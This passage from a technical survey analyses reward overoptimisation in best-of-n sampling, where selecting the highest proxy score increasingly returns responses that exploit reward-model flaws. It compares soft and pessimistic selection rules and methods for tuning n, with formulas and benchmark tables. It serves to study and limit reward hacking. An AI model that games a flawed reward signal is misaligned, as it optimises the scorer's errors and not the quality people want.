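T(n) = ∫₀¹ r(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du = r(1) − ∫₀¹ r′(u) uⁿ du,

where the second form comes from integrating by parts. Treating n as continuous and differentiating gives the benefit of a little more search:

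T′(n) = ∫₀¹ r′(u) uⁿ log(1/u) du.

The benefit is a weighted sum of the slopes of r. The weights are always positive, and they move towards the top percentiles as n grows. If true reward rises with proxy rank over most of the range and falls near the top, the rising part can dominate at first and the falling part dominates later. In the opening example, r jumps up by 0.5 at u = 0.90 and down by 1 at u = 0.99, so

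T′(n) = 0.0527 × 0.90ⁿ − 0.0101 × 0.99ⁿ.

The first term starts out larger but shrinks faster, and the two are equal at n = 17.4.

Khalaf and colleagues proved a more general result for methods that steadily shift probability towards higher-scoring responses as search effort increases, such as best-of-n and a variant in which n is random. They conclude that, with increasing effort, true reward either rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises.

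| Curve | Does a higher proxy rank mean better quality for most responses? | Does it at the very top? |
|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | Yes | Yes |
| Rise, then decline (reward hacking) | Yes | No |
| Decline, then rise ("reward grokking") | No | Yes |
| Immediate decline | No | No |

They state the single turning point for any bounded true reward, which is too broad, because the argument requires true reward itself to turn at most once as proxy rank rises. Suppose that the best-scoring hundredth of the exploits in the opening example, or one response in 10,000, are in fact excellent, with a true reward of 1. Average true reward then peaks at 0.76 around n = 17, falls to 0.05 around n = 460, and climbs again to 0.63 at n = 10,000 and eventually to 1. A method that looks for a single turning point, such as Khalaf and colleagues' tuning procedure HedgeTune, could miss the second rise,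 though in practice that rise may come too late to matter.

True reward can decline even when the proxy disagrees with it only in a small region. In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the proxy equal to the true reward except at the top of the ranking, where they reversed the relationship. True reward under best-of-n still rose and then fell. They also found declines with 44-million-parameter proxies trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, in some runs with a quarter of the labels wrong.

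For questions with right and wrong answers, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, reached the same four curves by another route. If a single draw is correct with probability p, and a correct answer outscores a wrong one with probability a, best-of-2 is correct with probability

p² + 2p(1 − p)a.

This exceeds p exactly when a is greater than one half, so the first extra draw helps whenever the reward model beats chance on pairs of right and wrong answers. When n is large, the outcome depends on whether the highest-scoring answers are correct.

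If both groups have Gaussian scores, correct answers can have the higher average and still lose at large n because the scores of wrong answers are more spread out. The best scores of the two groups draw level at roughly

n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)],

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for correct (c) and wrong (w) answers. Suppose the means differ by 1 and correct answers have a standard deviation of 1. If wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.2, n* is about 268,000, which few users would ever reach. If it is 1.4, n* is 23. Two reward models with the same average scores can therefore behave very differently under search. The formula is an approximation that ignores how often the base model is correct, and it marks where wrong answers catch up rather than the exact best n.

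Yano and colleagues then used six reward models from near the top of a recent ranking to score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. The problems covered mathematics, formal proofs and programming. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. In some settings accuracy fell at large n even with these recent reward models, while in others it kept rising or levelled off.

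Even where best-of-n keeps improving, an imperfect scorer makes it much less efficient. With a perfect checker, the chance of failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance that a single sample is correct, so it falls exponentially with n. Yano and colleagues proved that with Gaussian scores that favour correct answers, it falls only polynomially, up to smaller corrections.

### Search effort and preference data

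A reward model trained on more comparisons should support a harder search, but Gao and colleagues found no simple law for the amount of data. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence that the search may use, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

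√min{K, log M}.

More search helps only until K reaches about log M. After that, the data are the limit.

They derived the law from a simplified model of the problem. There is a large collection of possible responses, whose true rewards are independent Gaussian values with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of them suitable. The comparisons are between M pairs chosen without knowledge of the rewards. However cleverly a policy uses these comparisons, its gain over a base model that ignores reward is at most

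σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof treats K and M separately. For the divergence K, an inequality from information theory shows that moving K nats from the base model raises the average reward by at most K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). This also accounts for the early growth with √KL that Gao and colleagues measured.

M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. They provide no information about any other response, so choosing one of those brings no gain on average. About 2pM of the compared responses suit a given prompt. The best of N Gaussian values lies on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean, so the average gain is at most roughly σ√(2 log(2pM)).

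If one response in 100 suits a given prompt, increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, less than doubles the data limit, from 2.3 standard deviations to 4.2.

A matching construction shows that the bound is nearly achievable. It compares every pair among about √(2M) responses and uses the resulting ranking to choose. Because the number of ranked responses grows only as the square root of M, the logarithm is halved, and the construction guarantees about 71 percent of the maximum gain when K and M are large. Random errors in the labels don't change the form of the law, although more data may be needed before it applies.

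A 70-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model supplied the true reward. A four-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the researchers paired the responses to each prompt to make 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. Then they generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average true reward that best-of-n reached at any n. They also repeated the test with the tilted distribution in place of best-of-n, and with random errors in about a third of the labels.

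The table shows how much of the variation in the peak reward each candidate formula explained (R², where 1 is a perfect fit).

| Proxy, labels and method | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, exact, best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy, best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion, noisy, best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
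| 4 billion, exact, tilted | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They hardly distinguish growth in proportion to log M from growth in proportion to its square root, because log M only doubles over the whole range, from 6.4 to 12.6, and the two curves have nearly the same shape there. Statistical tests favoured the square root for the two larger proxies with exact labels, but there was no significant difference for the smallest proxy.

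The fits also test only how the peak depends on M, not whether K and M combine through a minimum as in the formula. The researchers increased M by adding prompts with 300 comparisons each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the variety of prompts rather than the number of comparisons.

The theoretical model also differs greatly from real reward models. It treats every response as unrelated to the others, so comparisons give no information about responses outside the dataset. In the experiment, the proxies had to score responses to prompts they had never seen, and they succeeded only by generalising. The true rewards weren't quite Gaussian either. For the four prompts the researchers examined, the distributions were skewed towards low values. The formula fits anyway, which suggests that it doesn't depend closely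 on these assumptions, but also means that the proof doesn't explain the fit.

The proof sets an upper limit on the gain but doesn't imply a decline. Its construction scores each response by its expected true reward given the comparisons. These scores don't overrate the chosen response on average, so a larger K can't lower the expected true reward. An ordinary reward model has no such guarantee, because it can give an unfamiliar response a very high score when the evidence supports only an average score.

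## Selection rules that limit reward hacking

Best-of-n overoptimises because it always returns the candidate with the highest score, even when that score is a mistake. The rules in this section can use the same base model, reward model and candidates, but they select less aggressively by limiting how much more likely a response can become than it was under the base model. If 1 in 100 of the base model's responses exploits a flaw in the reward model, a rule that makes no response more than ten times as likely returns an exploit at most 10 percent of the time, however many candidates it draws.

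### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n replaces the choice of the top score with a weighted lottery:

1. Draw n responses from the base model and score them.
2. Give candidate i the probability exp(rᵢ/β) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/β).
3. Return one candidate drawn with these probabilities.

The method becomes ordinary best-of-n as β approaches zero and a random pick, equivalent to one draw from the base model, as β grows. For a fixed β, the distribution of returned responses approaches the tilted distribution as n increases. Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues, who introduced the method, proved that the KL divergence between the two distributions shrinks in proportion to 1/n. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) extends this result to combinations of several models.

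In the earlier example, 90 percent of the base model's responses are ordinary, with a score of 0 and a true reward of 0.5. Another 9 percent are good, with a score of 1 and a true reward of 1, and the remaining 1 percent are exploits, with a score of 2 and a true reward of 0. Suppose four draws produce two ordinary responses, a good one and an exploit. At β = 1, their weights are 1, 1, 2.72 and 7.39, which add up to 12.11.

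| Response returned | Random pick | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | Best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (either one) | 50% | 31% | 17% | 3% | 0% |
| Good | 25% | 26% | 22% | 12% | 0% |
| Exploit | 25% | 43% | 61% | 85% | 100% |
| Average true reward | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0 |

Softer selection helps here because the batch contains an exploit. If the batch instead had three ordinary responses and one good one, best-of-4 would achieve a true reward of 1, while soft selection at β = 1 would achieve only 0.74.

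Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, show that if scores lie between 0 and 1, soft selection makes no response more than

n / [1 + (n − 1) exp(−1/β)]

times as likely. At β = 0.5 this limit is 6.7 for n = 64 and never exceeds 7.4, while best-of-64 can make a response 64 times as likely.

Unlike best-of-n, soft selection depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. In the example, the exploit's score of 2 gives it a large weight. With unlimited draws, even the best setting (β = 0.82) gives an average true reward of only 0.57, against 0.54 for the base model. Aminian et al. and Khalaf et al. therefore convert each score to its percentile among the base model's responses to that prompt. Exploits then score only slightly higher than good responses, and β = 0.056 gives an average true reward of 0.75. That is almost as good as best-of-n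 with the best choice of n (0.76 at n = 17), and it holds as n grows, whereas best-of-256 falls to 0.08.

With many draws, slightly lowering β, which sharpens selection, changes the average true reward in proportion to the covariance between true reward and proxy percentile among the responses currently returned. Lowering β therefore helps only while responses in that group with higher proxy scores still tend to have higher true reward. Khalaf and colleagues tested a single prompt with a proxy that was wrong only about the top 5 percent of responses. From n ≈ 50 onwards, the best β raised true reward by about 10 percent over best-of-n, but finding that β required knowing the true reward.

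### Best-of-Poisson

Khalaf and colleagues also proposed Best-of-Poisson, which randomises the number of draws. It samples k from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, then runs best-of-n with n = k + 1. The extra draw ensures there is always a response to return and brings the average to μ + 1 draws.

Averaging best-of-n's uⁿ over the random n gives u exp(μ(u − 1)), and differentiating gives the factor by which the rule multiplies the probability of a response at percentile u:

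(1 + μu) exp(μ(u − 1)).

A distribution tilted by percentiles has a factor proportional to exp(cu), where u is the percentile, and this factor has nearly the same shape as Best-of-Poisson's. When the two distributions have the same expected percentile, their KL divergences from the base model differ by at most 0.007 nats. Best-of-Poisson can therefore substitute for the tilted distribution; it takes little compute and has one parameter that can vary continuously. But it improves only slightly on best-of-n, for which the corresponding gap is at most about 0.02 nats.

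Best-of-Poisson also doesn't prevent overoptimisation. In the three-response example, true reward peaks at 0.75 near μ = 17 and then falls, because μ sets both the number of draws and the strength of selection.

### When soft selection beats hard selection

Regret is the expected true reward of some comparison policy minus that of the selection rule. Aminian and colleagues bound the regret of soft best-of-n relative to the best possible policy, using percentiles for both the proxy reward r and the true reward t. They measure the reward model's error by

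ε_β = β log E[exp((t(y) − r(y))²/β)],

where y is a draw from the base model. For large β this is the average squared error. As β shrinks it gives more weight to large errors, and in the limit it is the largest squared error on any response. Let C_t be 1 divided by the base model's probability of producing a response with the highest true reward, and define C_r in the same way for the proxy. The regret is then at most

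√ε_β (√C_r + √C_t) + √(2 log(1 + (C_r − 1)/n)) + β log C_t.

The first term accounts for the reward model's errors, the second for having only n draws, and the third for sometimes passing over the top candidate. The bound for best-of-n has no third term, but its first term contains the reward model's largest error on any response. Soft selection therefore has the better bound when the reward model is usually accurate but badly wrong about a few responses, while best-of-n has the better one when the reward model is perfect.

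These comparisons are between loose upper limits on regret, so the theory suggests when softening should help but not by how much. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the base model finds the best response 5 percent of the time, the reward model misjudges 5 percent of responses, and n is 256. The formula gives limits of about 5.2 for soft selection at its best β and 9.3 for best-of-n, although regret can't exceed 1 when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

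Aminian and colleagues also sampled up to 256 responses per prompt from a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, using prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. GPT-4o judged harmlessness on a scale from 0 to 1. With a strong reward model, harmlessness rose from about 0.50 to as much as 0.85. With a weak one, best-of-n got worse at large n. Soft selection reduced this decline but did not make the weak reward model useful, since all the scores stayed between about 0.48 and 0.52.

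### Why best-of-n can be suboptimal

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, asked how well any selection rule can do with an imperfect reward model. They measure the model's quality by its average squared error on the base model's responses,

ε² = E[(r(y) − t(y))²],

and compare the rule with a better policy π*. The base model's coverage of that policy is

C = Σ π*(y)² / p(y),

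where a smaller number means better coverage. If π* picks at random from the best tenth of the base model's responses, C is 10.

Coverage matters because ε measures error on typical responses from the base model, while π* may favour rare ones. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error on responses from π* can be as large as √C × ε. Huang and colleagues proved that, when C is at least 16, every selection rule has regret of at least a quarter of √C × ε on some problems, however much computation it uses.

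Best-of-n can fall well short of this standard. It makes a response up to n times as likely, so the reward model's errors can cause a loss as large as √n × ε. For example, a reward model with a root-mean-square error of ε = 0.05 could overrate 1 percent of responses by 0.5, since 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.05². If those responses get the highest scores, best-of-100 returns one of them 63 percent of the time.

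With rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants, Huang and colleagues' bound on the regret of best-of-n is

C log(1/ε²)/n + √n × ε.

A larger n reduces the first term by making good responses easier to find, but it increases the second. The best n is roughly (C/ε)^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors, which gives a regret of about C^(1/3) ε^(2/3). Reducing the reward model's error by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the best achievable regret by the same factor, but this bound by a factor of only 100. A matching lower bound shows that for every n there is a problem with good coverage on which best-of-n has a regret of at least order ε^(2/3).

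The gap closes when π* never makes any response much more likely than the base model does. If the largest ratio π*(y)/p(y) is C∞, then best-of-n with n slightly above C∞ has a regret of about √C∞ × ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. For questions with right and wrong answers, π* can be the base model restricted to correct answers. This makes every correct answer more likely by the same factor, so C∞ equals C and tuned best-of-n is nearly optimal.

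### A rule that separates sampling from caution

In best-of-n, n sets both how widely the program searches and how far it trusts the reward model. Huang and colleagues' algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, uses a separate parameter γ for trust. It aims for the policy that maximises

expected proxy reward − γ × χ² divergence from the base model,

where the χ² divergence is half of the policy's own C minus 1. The solution is

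π(y) = p(y) × max{0, (r(y) − λ)/γ},

with the threshold λ chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. Weights grow in a straight line with the score instead of exponentially, and responses below the threshold get no weight. The algorithm approximates this policy as follows:

1. Draw n responses and score them.
2. Find the λ for which the average of max{0, (rᵢ − λ)/γ} over the draws equals 1.
3. Go through a set of draws, accepting each with probability max{0, r − λ}/(R − λ), where R is the highest possible score.
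4. Return the first accepted response. If the program accepts none, return one further draw.

In the example with three kinds of response, γ = 0.11 gives λ = 0. The program never accepts an ordinary response, accepts a good one half the time, and always accepts an exploit. It needs about 18 draws on average and returns a good response 82 percent of the time, which gives a true reward of 0.82.

Once n is large enough for the chosen γ, the regret is at most a constant times

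√C × ε + γC + ε²/γ.

None of these terms depends on n. With C = 4, ε = 0.05 and γ = ε/√C = 0.025, each term is 0.1, and the total matches the unavoidable limit up to a constant. Quality can still fall as n grows if the rule starts out better than its guarantee, but the guarantee doesn't weaken. However, the user must choose γ without knowing C or ε. The straight-line weights also reduce computation. Rejection sampling with them needs draws roughly in proportion to R/γ, whereas with a KL penalty of the same strength it can need exp(R/γ).

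Huang and colleagues compared the algorithm with best-of-8,192 on school mathematics (GSM8K), the mathematics and chemistry parts of MMLU, and competition mathematics (MATH). The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single response from Phi-3-Mini, with four reward models.

| | OASST | Gemma-RM | Llama-RM | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, InferenceTimePessimism | +0.9 | +5.6 | +12.0 | +12.4 |
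| GSM8K, best-of-8,192 | −5.6 | +4.1 | +12.1 | +13.1 |
| MMLU, InferenceTimePessimism | −0.7 | +14.3 | +24.5 | +21.1 |
| MMLU, best-of-8,192 | −5.6 | +7.6 | +25.4 | +16.2 |
| MATH, InferenceTimePessimism | +3.4 | +18.4 | +41.5 | +26.7 |
| MATH, best-of-8,192 | +3.3 | +15.4 | +41.7 | +21.7 |

The margins of error are about 1 point on GSM8K, 4 on MATH and 5 to 6 on MMLU, so the only clear difference is on GSM8K with the weakest reward model. The comparison also favours the new algorithm, because the researchers picked its best γ but didn't tune n for best-of-n. All the answers were graded as either right or wrong, and their theory predicts that tuned best-of-n does well in that case. Aminian and colleagues tried the algorithm on their harmlessness prompts and found that it performed about as well as soft best-of-n, which is easier to implement.

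### Optimality for win rate

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, replaced both measures behind Huang and colleagues' result. (Block is an author of both papers.) They judge a rule by its true win rate against the base model, and a reward model by its pairwise error, ε_pw. The pairwise error is the probability that the proxy and the true reward disagree about which of two random responses is better. If only one of them rates the responses as tied, that counts as half a disagreement.

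They measure coverage by how much of π*'s probability exceeds M times the base model's:

E_M = Σ max{0, π*(y) − M p(y)}.

If π* always returns a response that the base model gives 1 percent of the time, then E₂₀ is 1 − 0.20 = 0.80 and E₁₀₀ is zero.

They proved that no rule can guarantee a win-rate regret below a constant times the smallest value of

M × ε_pw + E_M

over all M. Best-of-n reaches this limit, apart from a logarithmic factor, when n is well chosen. The argument uses the fact that best-of-n makes each response at most n times as likely, and so makes disagreements at most n times as frequent. Some problems also require about M draws even with a perfect reward model, so best-of-n doesn't waste computation either.

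A badly chosen n can still lead to reward hacking. Sriraman and Block's remedy is to draw N responses and return a random one from the N/M with the highest scores. With N = 1,000 and M = 10, the program picks at random from the top 100. As N grows, the rule approaches the base model restricted to its top-scoring tenth, which is also what the threshold rule in Beirami and colleagues' analysis returns. Here the cutoff comes from ranks within the batch, so it adjusts to each prompt automatically. The regret is at most a constant times

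E_M + M × ε_pw + 1/N,

so extra draws can only improve the guarantee.

The next table shows the results of applying each rule to the example with three kinds of response. Each rule uses the setting that gives the highest true reward, which a real user would not know. The results assume unlimited draws, except for best-of-17.

| Rule | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
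| Best-of-17 | 17% | 68% | 16% | 0.76 |
| Soft selection by score, β = 0.82 | 68% | 23% | 9% | 0.57 |
| Soft selection by percentile, β = 0.056 | 17% | 67% | 16% | 0.75 |
| χ² penalty, γ = 0.11 | 0% | 82% | 18% | 0.82 |
| Random choice from the top tenth | 0% | 90% | 10% | 0.90 |

The top-tenth rule returns fewer exploits than best-of-17 even though it moves further from the base model, with a KL divergence of 2.3 nats compared with 1.9. It does so because it makes no response more than ten times as likely as it is under the base model. The same limit would be a drawback if the top 1 percent were the best responses instead of exploits, because the rule would still return them only 10 percent of the time.

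### Why the two theorems are compatible

The results about best-of-n differ because win rate doesn't measure the size of a loss. Suppose 1 percent of responses have a true reward of 1 and the rest have rewards spread between 0 and 0.1. A rule that returns the best of the rest has an expected reward 0.9 lower than a rule that always returns a response worth 1. But it beats 99 percent of the base model's responses, so its win rate is only half a percentage point lower. Huang and colleagues' lower bound relies on rare responses that the proxy scores incorrectly. Such errors can make best-of-n far from optimal in expected reward while barely affecting its win rate.

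Either error measure can also be large while the other is small. Doubling all the scores can make the squared error large without causing any pairwise disagreement, and tiny errors can reverse the order of many nearly equal responses while the squared error stays close to zero. Sriraman and Block show that a small pairwise error can't by itself guarantee a high expected reward, and that the χ² rule's win-rate regret can be any number of times larger than the top-fraction rule's.

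When answers are either right or wrong, the two objectives agree, because a higher win rate means higher accuracy. If the base model is correct with probability p and the selection rule with probability a, the rule's win rate is 1/2 + (a − p)/2. Both papers find that tuned best-of-n is close to optimal.

Win rate suits chat assistants trained and evaluated on comparisons, where numerical scores have no natural unit. Expected reward suits tasks where the size of a failure matters, such as those scored on cost, the share of tests passed or the severity of harm. A win rate can count a dangerous answer and a slightly dull one as equal losses, so a good win rate gives little assurance about rare disasters.

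Both guarantees are also conservative. In the three-response example the pairwise error is only 2 percent, but n × ε_pw reaches 1 at n = 50, and from there the bound is uninformative. Benchmarks often measure win rate against a different model, such as GPT-4. Sriraman and Block's bounds then grow by the largest ratio, over all responses, of that model's probability to the base model's. This ratio could be enormous for a much stronger model.

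### Adjusting the rule to each prompt

Exponential weights exploit a good reward model, while straight-line weights limit the damage from a bad one. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, choose between them separately for each prompt. With scores between 0 and 1, a candidate's weight is

[1 + (a − 1) r/β]^(1/(a − 1)).

The weight approaches exp(r/β) as a approaches 1, and is linear in the score r at a = 2. With β = 0.1, a score of 0.9 gets 55 times the weight of a score of 0.5 in the exponential case, 2.5 times at a = 1.5, and 1.7 times at a = 2.

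The method sets a by how closely the best scores crowd towards the maximum. It takes the K highest scores, with K about √n, and computes

κ = average of log[(1 − next score)/(1 − score)],

where the "next score" is the one ranked K + 1. It then sets a = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is a fixed constant. With K = 2 and κ₀ = 0.1, top scores of 0.90, 0.84 and 0.80 give κ = 0.46 and a = 1.82, so selection is cautious. Scores of 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50 give κ = 0.03 and a = 1.23, so it is more aggressive.

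Hsu and colleagues call a large κ a heavy tail, meaning that many responses score near the maximum. Kwa and colleagues studied a different condition, in which errors are rare and unbounded. Hsu and colleagues show that straight-line weights have the smaller penalty for a given reward error when κ is large, and that exponential weights gain more when high scores are rare. But κ depends only on proxy scores, so it can't be used to tell whether many responses score near the maximum because the reward model is easy to fool or because the question is easy.

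The experiments used the same three benchmarks and four reward models as Huang and colleagues' main comparison, with base models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. Another test used general instructions from AlpacaFarm and a larger reward model's scores in place of true reward. As n rose from 1 to 1,024, best-of-n and soft best-of-n typically improved and then declined, while the χ² rule levelled off early. Best-of-Tails reached a higher true reward than the χ² rule and avoided the decline.

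The advantage over the χ² rule may be partly due to how Hsu and colleagues define that rule. Their formula makes a response's weight proportional to its score and omits Huang and colleagues' threshold λ, which can exclude weak responses. Without the threshold, a response scoring 0.9 gets at most 1.8 times the weight of one scoring 0.5. If the experiments used this version, it would level off earlier than the original algorithm. Hsu and colleagues also warn that estimates of κ are noisy below about 50 samples.

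### Combining the scorer with the base model's own confidence

The base model's probability for a response is a second signal that a selection rule can use. Wang and colleagues weight each candidate by

exp((a − 1) log p(y) + b × r(y)).

At a = 1 this is soft best-of-n with β = 1/b. Increasing a favours responses with high probability under the base model, so a high proxy score on an improbable response counts for less. SLOP (sharpened logarithmic opinion pool) extends this to any number of language models and reward models, each with its own weight. SLOP fits the weights, which can be negative, to a small set of questions with known answers.

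The first experiment used ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice questions with images. The base model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, answered 63.4 percent correctly when sampling and 66.1 percent when always choosing its most probable answer. The researchers paired it with an artificial reward model whose accuracy they could set, fitted the weights on 200 questions and tested on 4,041 others. Following the reward model alone worked well only when it was accurate. The fitted combination generally beat either model alone. When the reward model's accuracy fell below about 40 percent, roughly the level of random guessing, the fitted b became negative. A reward model that reliably favours wrong answers is still informative, but detecting this requires questions with known answers.

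The second experiment combined four small language models on GSM8K. One model generated up to 200 candidates, and all four scored each candidate by its average log-probability per token. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over values of n, the number of candidates, from 20 to 200. The best-of-n column shows results for the most successful of several scorers.

| Model writing the candidates | Single response | Best-of-n | SLOP, sampling | SLOP, highest score |
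|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7 | 59.4 | 60.1 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1 | 63.2 | 64.2 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6 | 75.5 | 76.1 | 76.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5 | 84.5 | 83.9 | 84.3 |

After the weights were fitted, choosing the highest combined score beat random selection for all four models. This agrees with Aminian and colleagues' conclusion that softening mainly helps when the scorer is poor. Compared with best-of-n using its most successful scorer, SLOP with hard selection gained between 1.4 and 3.4 points for the three weaker models and nothing for Phi-3.5-mini.

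Much of the improvement for the weaker models appears to come from having a stronger model score their answers. When Gemma-3-1B wrote the candidates, the fitted weight was 33.9 for Phi-3.5-mini and almost zero for Gemma. A user who can run Phi-3.5-mini as a scorer could also ask it directly. A single response from it is correct 81.5 percent of the time, more often than any combination in which a weaker model writes the answers.

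## Choosing the search budget and strengthening the scorer

Every selection rule has a setting, such as n or β, whose best value depends on the true reward. We can't find that value from the proxy score alone, because the winner's average proxy score rises with n no matter how bad the reward model is.

*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* reports experiments on GSM8K that stored 512 responses to each of 1,319 test questions from three small language models, and selected among them with OASST, an open reward model with 1.4 billion parameters. As n grew, the selected response's score kept rising, while accuracy peaked and then fell. For Qwen3.5-4B, accuracy was highest at n = 1, and best-of-256 lowered it by 1.5 percentage points. With a different reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, best-of-256 raised the same model's accuracy by 3.1 points. Choosing n therefore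 requires some true-reward labels.

### Estimating the value of best-of-n from one label per prompt

The obvious approach is to run best-of-n at each candidate n and label the winners, but each n then needs its own labels. The paper's method uses labels on ordinary responses instead, such as feedback that a company has already collected. It needs one labelled response per prompt and M further responses without labels, where M is at least n − 1. It never uses the base model's probabilities, so it works through a commercial interface. The steps are:

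1. Using separate data, fit a predictor m(y) of the true reward. It can be rough, and a language-model judge can also fill this role.
2. For each prompt, score the labelled response and the M extra ones with the reward model.
3. Consider every possible group of n responses from this pool, and average m over the groups' winners. A counting formula gives the average without listing the groups.
4. Correct the result with the label. Add w × (t − m), where t is the labelled response's true reward, m is its predicted reward, and w is the factor by which best-of-n makes that response more likely.
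5. Average over all prompts, and repeat steps 3 to 5 for each n with the same pool.

The weight w depends only on the labelled response's rank. If L of the M extra responses score lower than the labelled one and there are no ties, w is n × C(L, n − 1) / C(M, n − 1), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The table shows a pool of four responses with n = 2, which gives six possible pairs.

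| Rank by reward model | Predicted chance of being correct | Pairs won | Weight if this is the labelled response |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 3 | 2.00 |
| Second | 0.5 | 2 | 1.33 |
| Third | 0.4 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Fourth | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

Step 3 gives (3 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.4)/6 = 0.53. If the labelled response is the second one and is correct, the prompt contributes 0.53 + 1.33 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.20. If it is wrong, the prompt contributes −0.13. A single prompt's contribution can fall below 0 or above 1, but the average over prompts is an unbiased estimate of best-of-2's accuracy.

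Statisticians call this type of estimator doubly robust because it stays accurate on average if either the predictions or the weights are right. Here the weights are right on average by construction, so a poor predictor makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it.

The noise is severe at large n because a labelled response counts only if it ranks near the top of its pool. On GSM8K at n = 256, 3,973 labels carried about as much information as 25 equally weighted ones. The nominal 95 percent confidence intervals were 13 to 36 percentage points wide, yet contained the true accuracy only 75 to 90 percent of the time.

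The paper offers two rules for choosing n. One takes the n with the highest estimate. The other, Safe Improvement, computes a lower confidence limit on each n's gain over a single response and takes the n with the highest limit, or n = 1 if no limit is above zero. The limits account for comparing many values of n at once. With enough data, Safe Improvement does worse than a single response at most 5 percent of the time.

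The next table gives the average change in test accuracy, in percentage points, from a single response to best-of-n with the chosen n. "Predictions only" leaves out the correction in step 4.

| Reward model and base model | Always n = 256 | Predictions only | Doubly robust, highest estimate | Doubly robust, Safe Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, Gemma-2-2B | +4.23 | +4.84 | +4.51 | +3.98 |
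| OASST, Llama-3.2-3B | −0.51 | +0.33 | −0.09 | −0.05 |
| OASST, Qwen3.5-4B | −1.50 | −0.28 | −0.82 | −0.19 |
| Skywork, Gemma-2-2B | +23.71 | +23.71 | +22.91 | +20.57 |
| Skywork, Llama-3.2-3B | +15.92 | +15.92 | +15.07 | +14.12 |
| Skywork, Qwen3.5-4B | +3.11 | +3.11 | +2.91 | +2.23 |

For Qwen with OASST, choosing the n with the highest estimate led to a harmful n in 73 percent of repetitions. Safe Improvement led to one in 14 percent, well above the promised 5 percent, because the intervals are too narrow at large n.

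In all six cases, choosing n from the uncorrected predictions gave a better result than choosing the n with the highest doubly robust estimate. The predicted accuracies were off by up to 10 points, but the error was nearly the same at every n, so it didn't change which n looked best. The predictor was also favourable to the uncorrected method, because it was a curve fitted on 3,500 other questions to convert the reward model's score into a chance of being correct. In a simulation where the predictor greatly overrated rare bad responses, the uncorrected method chose n = 256 and did harm every time, while neither doubly robust rule ever did. The correction is therefore worth the noise it adds mainly when nobody knows whether the predictor can be trusted.

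### HedgeTune

Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune looks for the n at which the derivative of best-of-n's expected true reward is zero. If t(u) is the average true reward of responses at percentile u of the proxy score, the condition is

∫₀¹ t(u) (1 + n log u) uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0.

The factor 1 + n log u is positive above u = exp(−1/n) and negative below it. At n = 16 the boundary is 0.94, so increasing n slightly shifts probability from the bottom 94 percent of responses to the top 6 percent. HedgeTune stops at the n where the two groups have the same average true reward, with each response weighted by how much probability it gains or loses.

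The program scores a calibration set with both the proxy and the true reward, converts the proxy scores to percentiles, and replaces the integral with a sum over the set. It then uses a method such as bisection to find the n that makes the sum zero, and rounds n to a whole number. Similar conditions set β in soft best-of-n and μ in Best-of-Poisson. The sum can also be zero where true reward stops falling and starts to rise, so a user should check that true reward is lower on both sides of the chosen value.

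Unlike the doubly robust method, HedgeTune needs the true reward of every calibration response and gives no margin of error. The labeled responses also have to include the top of the ranking. At n = 256, only the top 0.4 percent, or about 39 out of 10,000 responses, lie above the boundary. Khalaf and colleagues suggest using a stronger reward model or a language-model judge for this one-time calibration, but any errors in that model or judge will affect the calibration.

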